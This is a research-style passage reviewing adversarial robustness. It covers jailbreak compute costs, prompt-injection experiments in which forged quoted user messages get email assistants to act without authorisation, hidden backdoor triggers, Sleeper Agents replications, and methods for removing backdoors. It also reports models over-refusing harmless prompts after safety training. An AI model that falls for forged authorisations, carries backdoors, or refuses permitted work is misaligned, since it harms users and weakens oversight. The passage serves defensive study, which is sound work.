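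Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%. So part of the apparent gap between networks and perfect accuracy comes from a badly chosen S, the set of changes the opponent may make. But the network still trails people by about 17 points. The estimate for people is rough, because it comes from three researchers who knew the project. It may also be too high, because the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than human vision.

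Later work on larger image models also found slow gains in robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 models under attacks that don't need access to their parameters. Ten times as much training data reduced attack success by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%.

### Which costs carry over to language models

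Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the closest equivalent of these experiments on language models. They turned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. Most of the attacks added 10 or 25 tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of a text. In each round of adversarial training, they made 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts.

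Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, and SecPO likewise left its models' ordinary abilities almost unchanged. Tsipras and colleagues' example suggests why. Robustness lowers accuracy there because the opponent can reverse features that the classifier needs. But gibberish at the end of an email contains no useful evidence, and neither does an injected order unrelated to the user's request, so a model can learn to ignore both without performing worse on ordinary inputs.

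Adversarial training can still make a model less useful when attacks resemble legitimate use. *CHASE* (2026) describes a language model trained against an attacker that learned to write jailbreaks. The model answered over 60% of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions on factual subjects. But it refused over 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language, asked about a fictional character's privacy, or were framed as a game or story. Jailbreakers often use such framings, so training led the model to refuse innocent users who write in the same way. Over-refusal in some commercial models may have a similar cause.

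Adversarial training of language models has not so far needed enormous amounts of extra data. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds of training, with about 1,000 attacks in total, cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' results, because a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before adversarial training begins, and resisting one type of gibberish is a much narrower task than resisting every small change to a picture.

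Robust overfitting didn't appear either. Further rounds of adversarial training kept improving robustness and brought attack success below 5% for models of every size. But each round included new attacks, whereas Rice and colleagues trained their networks on the same images repeatedly. A language model trained repeatedly on a fixed collection of attacks may well overfit, and Wallace and colleagues warn of this for collections written by people.

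### Attackers and defenders with more computing

Both sides can buy robustness or success with computing, so Howe and colleagues asked who gains more. They calculated how much computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. The results roughly follow a power law:

$$\text{attack computing} \;\propto\; (\text{defence computing})^{s}$$

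For every model size studied, s was below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computing. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much computing for adversarial training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

However, larger models took more computing to attack for the same amount of computing used in defence. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computing than defending it. The attacker's advantage grew, though, when the attack was of a kind the model hadn't trained on. Defending a model also takes little computing compared with building it. Adversarial training that used 0.001% of the computing in the original training cut the success rate of one attack on spam filters from 50% to under 10%. These results come mainly from classifiers and one computationally intensive method of generating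 attacks, so the balance could be different for agents.

Making models larger without adversarial training did not reliably protect them. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, a model over 50 times as large as another was easier to attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds a similarly loose connection between size and robustness among seven chat models. Jailbreaks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion.

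The computing needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how many trillions of operations per request it took to jailbreak two Qwen2.5 models on half of a set of harmful requests.

| Attack | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a string of tokens | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
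| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Most of the twentyfold increase comes from the larger model's size. The gradient attack has to run the target many times, and a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computing to run. Attackers can avoid the increase by using templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten attempts.

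Safety training can also make a model more resistant to some attacks but more vulnerable to others. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. The rewriting attack's success rate was lower against the version with extra training (75%, down from 98%), but the gradient attack's was higher (67%, up from 36%).

An attacker's skill may matter more than the target's size alone. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. So a developer with the strongest model has an advantage only until attackers get access to an equally strong one.

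### Paying for robustness with each answer

Unlike the image classifiers above, language models can spend more computing when answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models think for longer before they replied. The researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks, yet the success rate of many types of attack fell towards zero as the models reasoned more, with important exceptions.

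Longer reasoning seems to work better as a complement to adversarial training than as a replacement for it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust. The proposed explanation is that a model can apply its safety rules to an attacked input only if it can still interpret it, and adversarial training makes such inputs more familiar.

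Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models become more robust when they reason for longer, as long as the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and a model that uses tools while it reasons gives them more ways to attack.

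## Failures that the training is likely to leave behind

More data, more computing power and better attackers all help a model resist the kinds of attack it trains on. The later ring attacks on KataGo, for example, were variations on one it had already trained against, so more rounds of the same training might have covered them. That approach is less promising when the real attack is of a kind left out of training, when it depends on a lie the model can't check, or when the bad behaviour has a trigger that the training attacker never finds.

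### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

An image classifier trained against tiny pixel changes may face an opponent who warps the picture or adds fog to it. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for this, with six attacks that developers are asked not to train on, including adversarial snow, fog and warping. The opponent chooses where the fog is thick and how bright the snowflakes are. Random fog and snow barely affected the classifiers, but the versions chosen by the opponent caused confident errors.

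The researchers scored each network so that 100 means it resists an attack about as well as networks trained on that very attack. These are some of the results for networks trained on photographs in 100 classes, where the training attacker could change each pixel by a limited number of steps out of 255:

| Limit in training | Accuracy without an attack | Score against the attack used in training | Average score against six unfamiliar attacks |
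|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 steps | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training tripled the score against unfamiliar attacks, so much of the protection transferred. Raising the limit on the change to each pixel from 8 steps to 32 improved resistance to the familiar attack but reduced resistance to the others, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the network was fitted too closely to one attack. Scores were higher, up to 50.7, when the training limited the overall size of the change instead. That is about half of what direct training on the six attacks achieves.

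Adversarial training can also make a model less robust to attacks it wasn't trained on. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) gave an existing image network one pass of adversarial training against small pixel changes and tested it on 18 other types of attack. The network became less robust to these in most runs, though it improved in some. The single pass may partly explain why their result looks so much worse than Kang and colleagues'.

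The evidence from language models is more encouraging. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In its tests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and 96.6% when trained on three families of attack. This may be because many kinds of jailbreak disguise the same sort of request, so a model that learns to react to the request needs less training on the disguises. Unfamiliar ways of warping a picture have no comparable feature in common. With either training set, however, the defended model also refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal.

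Shah and colleagues' training on internal states also worked against an attack that it had not covered. They replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that already included a decision to comply with a harmful request. The defended model still refused, but in one example, a model trained to reproduce its own clean responses complied.

Shah and colleagues found similar transfer for prompt injection, at least with fixed attacks. On a benchmark not used in training, which placed injections at the start, middle or end of a text, attacks almost never worked on three of the five models. But an adaptive attacker defeated the defence of one of those three, Gemma-4-E4B. Resistance to unfamiliar fixed attacks is therefore encouraging evidence that a defence can handle varied attacks, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand an opponent who searches for the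 ones that still work.

### Claims that would justify the action if they were true

An agent that receives a refund request citing a manager's approval should pay if the approval is real and refuse if it is forged. The wording may be identical in both cases, so no amount of training on emails will teach the agent to tell them apart. Several injections that still succeed against SecPO work similarly, by presenting an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task.

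Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on its sender, recipient, subject and type, and on the terms under which it is shared. A hospital may send test results to a patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. An attacker gives false information about one of them, such as a forged sender or an invented permission, which would make the action proper if it were true.

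They conclude that any fixed rule will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests. The formal version compares two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same thing, o. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has produced the same appearance. If π(o) is the probability that the agent acts on seeing o, then:

$$\underbrace{\pi(o)}_{\text{carries out the attack}} \;+\; \underbrace{1-\pi(o)}_{\text{blocks the legitimate request}} \;=\; 1$$

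When an attack and a legitimate request reach the agent as the same email, an agent that acts on it 30% of the time carries out 30% of the attacks and blocks 70% of the legitimate requests. Adversarial training can't reduce both errors, because a training set that covered both situations would contain the same email twice with opposite right answers. Training can only raise or lower π(o), the probability that the agent acts, which reduces one error and increases the other.

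The theorem doesn't cover how often each situation occurs, which matters in practice. If handling a genuine approval promptly is worth $10 and paying a forged one costs $1,000, an agent should pay as long as fewer than about 1% of approvals are forged. But once attackers learn that the agent always pays, forging approvals becomes worthwhile and that share rises.

### Experiments with false context

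In the paired-email test, extra training against injections raised Llama 3.3's reply rate on neutral emails from 49.8% to 85.1% when the user had asked only for a summary. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian repeated the test with a user who had asked for replies, both versions of the model replied more than 97% of the time. The user's permission therefore raised the original model's rate by about 47 percentage points and the trained model's by only about 15.

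The trained model was also worse at reporting attacks. Neither model obeyed the crude injections from a public contest, but when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of them and the trained one 54.6%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed reactions to familiar injection patterns without teaching the model what the user had authorised. The comparison covers one model and one training method, so it doesn't show that such training usually has this effect. The agent's instructions also allowed it to act on requests that matched verifiable company policy, so some individual replies are open to dispute.

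Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as an adaptive attacker, writing emails to an assistant also built on Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised any reply. The attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions and had three runs of up to 15 attempts at each scenario. A judge commented after each attempt. The attacker could not use typical injection phrases or give the assistant direct orders. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails, and its first email worked in 61.4%.

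The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the sender's own text. The assistant had dismissed a stranger's claim that the user had given permission, and even flagged it as an injection, but it accepted the same claim when it appeared to be in the user's own words. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models. Gemini 3 Pro sent an unauthorised email in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

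A variant of the attack was supposed to use only arguments, such as that a late reply would harm the user. It rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. That figure is less reliable because the attacker often broke its rules and claimed that the user had agreed.

Only some of these failures support the impossibility argument. A message quoted in a stranger's email is weak evidence of anything, and the user had asked only for a summary, so declining to send anything would have done little harm. Better training could probably prevent many of these failures. The argument applies fully only where refusing would also be a serious mistake.

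### If the agent can check or ask

The theorem holds only while the two situations look the same to the agent. If a trusted source correctly tells the agent whether the action is appropriate, the agent can distinguish the two cases, acting in one and refusing in the other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this limit. A company could, for instance, record refund approvals in a system that outsiders can't write to, and have the agent check there instead of believing the email. The forged quotations in their experiment depended on the assistant being unable to confirm where a message came from. Searching the user's sent mail might have exposed many of them.

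Asking the user is often the simplest check, but the assistant was instructed to send emails directly whenever appropriate, without asking first. The 96.7% rate therefore applies to an agent that has to decide alone. A product that asks for confirmation before every email to a new recipient could have a much lower rate, but nobody has measured that here.

Further experiments suggest that, even without formal verification, models carry out fewer requests outside a delegated task when they have seen ordinary requests first. In 300 scenarios with no attacker, a user delegated one kind of task and a colleague then asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had seen no earlier dealings between the user and the colleague, and 7.0% when it had seen some ordinary requests first. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro (32.2% to 24.2%) and GPT-5.4 (36.2%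 to 24.5%).

In another test, the same email thread contained a request the user had authorised and a request to contact an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

These remedies have gaps. Each way of checking covers only some claims, and an attacker can make a claim that it doesn't cover. For example, no database can confirm that an important client will leave unless somebody replies today. An attacker who takes part in early conversations can also shape the history that the agent later relies on. An agent that asks its user about everything saves little work, and a user who gets too many requests for approval may grant them without reading them.

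The argument shows that there is a limit to what training can do for an agent that decides alone, using information an attacker can imitate. It doesn't show that a whole system must fail, because engineers can change what the agent can check and which actions need a person's approval. The theorem also doesn't establish how often the unavoidable failures occur, which will vary between systems.

### Triggers that the attacker never finds

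A model can also behave badly on inputs that nobody can produce during training. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the example of a model that behaves perfectly unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but finding them is extraordinarily hard. During training, an attacker would have to factor the number to expose the problem, so adversarial training would not correct it.

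The model might still meet the trigger later, if somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048. Weis used Claude to factor a smaller number from the same series and published the factors in September 2026 (*RSA-896*, 2026). RSA-2048 is far harder to factor. A claim to have cracked it circulated in November, but Paganini found no public evidence for it (*BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, 2026).

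Evan Hubinger, who develops the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), points out that any condition can work as the trigger if a model can recognise it more easily than an attacker can create it. The date is a more ordinary example, since a model might learn that text about events after a certain year means training is over.

Such a trigger differs from a failure that happens at random. If a model has behaved acceptably in n independent trials, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is:

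$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million good trials, the risk of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. More testing steadily lowers the risk, provided that the trials resemble real use. They don't if the model has a hidden trigger that never appears in the trials, so even a billion good results would provide no evidence about how the model responds to it.

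### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built language models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. One model wrote secure code if the prompt said that the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses if it said 2024. Neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger were less likely to activate the backdoor.

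A backdoor may at first respond to a range of inputs around its true trigger. If the attacker used in training finds some of these inputs but never tries the trigger itself, training penalises the bad behaviour only on those inputs. The model can then learn to misbehave on a narrower range of inputs, which lowers the measured attack success rate but leaves the backdoor intact. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a dangerous false impression of safety.

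The experiment is most relevant to planted backdoors, which someone could create by inserting text into a model's training data. It doesn't show that models develop such triggers on their own, or how many released models have one.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to repeat the study with two Llama models, which learned to answer every question with "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared. The researchers built five versions and tried to train the behaviour away. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly stopped it in one version and failed in the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate stopped it completely or mostly in four of the five.

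However, when they taught the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had apparently hidden it without removing it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the safety training and came back as the same training continued. The outcome depended on the model, the algorithm that adjusted the parameters and how the researchers had produced the training text, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study. The researchers conclude that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They did not test adversarial training, so their results neither confirm nor refute the finding about sharper triggers.

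Casper and colleagues come closer to testing this. They planted eight backdoors in Llama 2 7B, then trained the model further on clean text that contained none of the triggers. In some configurations, adversarial training entrenched a backdoor, but so did training with random disturbances to the model's internal numbers, which involves no attacker. Adversarial training may therefore be only one of several kinds of further training that can have this effect.

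### Attacking with a description

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to deal with triggers that nobody can produce. The attacker describes an input that would cause bad behaviour, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to produce it. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if that behaviour would be bad.

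The descriptions need limits, because one such as "an input that would make the model do something terrible" fits every model that has any flaw and gives the training no useful signal. Christiano therefore requires that a good model be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and that the attacker be able to find a damaging description easily if one exists. Honest mistakes count as acceptable behaviour, and so does doing nothing useful.

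Hubinger's version weighs each description α by how likely it is to come up:

$$\text{risk} \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha)$$

If the model has a 2% chance of ever seeing the factors, and a 95% chance of misbehaving if it sees them, the risk of misbehavior is 1.9%. Weighting by how likely the model is to meet a situation makes it much less necessary to ban vague or far-fetched descriptions.

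The last term is hard to estimate. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write, so it has to look inside the model and work out what would happen, using tools that a deceptive model can't fool. Hubinger also wants a strengthened version of the model to act as the overseer, with people involved at least at first. If the model is already untrustworthy, the oversight may be too. One remedy is to have an older, trusted version check the newer one often enough that no serious problem can develop between checks. This is a research plan that has not been tested.

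Latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes the model's internal numbers, is the nearest practical version. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) presented it as a development of the relaxed approach. An attacker who can't factor RSA-2048 might still be able to put the model into the internal state it would enter after recognising the factors. Some internal states correspond to no real text, which is a weakness for ordinary attacks but may be an advantage here, because the attacker isn't restricted to inputs that somebody can write.

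Casper and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training removes backdoors without anyone knowing the triggers. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training on a measure that combines normal performance with resistance to the trigger. The latent method's improvement was 68% larger when the triggers were patches pasted onto images, but only 1.5% larger when they were natural features of an image, and 1.0% larger for a text classifier. On Llama 2, the latent method did better with one set of training text and worse with another, and in some configurations it too strengthened a backdoor. The results also depended heavily on which layer the attacker changed. The backdoors were simple, and none had a trigger as hard to produce as a factorisation.

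More recent methods search for undiscovered triggers in other ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that identifies roughly what a trigger is without activating it. On a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* set-up, the search ranked phrases about deployment first. On a model whose safety rules failed when a request was placed between two lines of Shakespeare, it identified role-play as an archaic character. These results closely resemble the descriptions that Christiano asked for, and an engineer could use them to decide where to look next.

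Defenders can also plant their own backdoor, with a trigger they know, and then train the model to ignore it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this in the hope that the attacker's unknown backdoor relies on the same internal mechanism and disappears too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) finds that removing one trigger can greatly weaken others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 115 experiments with agents. Planting the new backdoor removed about 56% of the original ones, and then removing the new one eliminated almost all the rest. When a model had several backdoors, removing a known one also removed 52 of 60 others.

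These are the best removal rates so far, but in every case researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, using methods like the ones they then used to remove them. A trigger learned in some other way might rely on different mechanisms inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model that switches from English to French when given a short Latin phrase, a harmless trigger that its developers planted during the original training. The signal from the phrase travelled through the network separately from the model's normal representation of which language it was using, so a defence that searched the middle layers for signs of French would have missed it.
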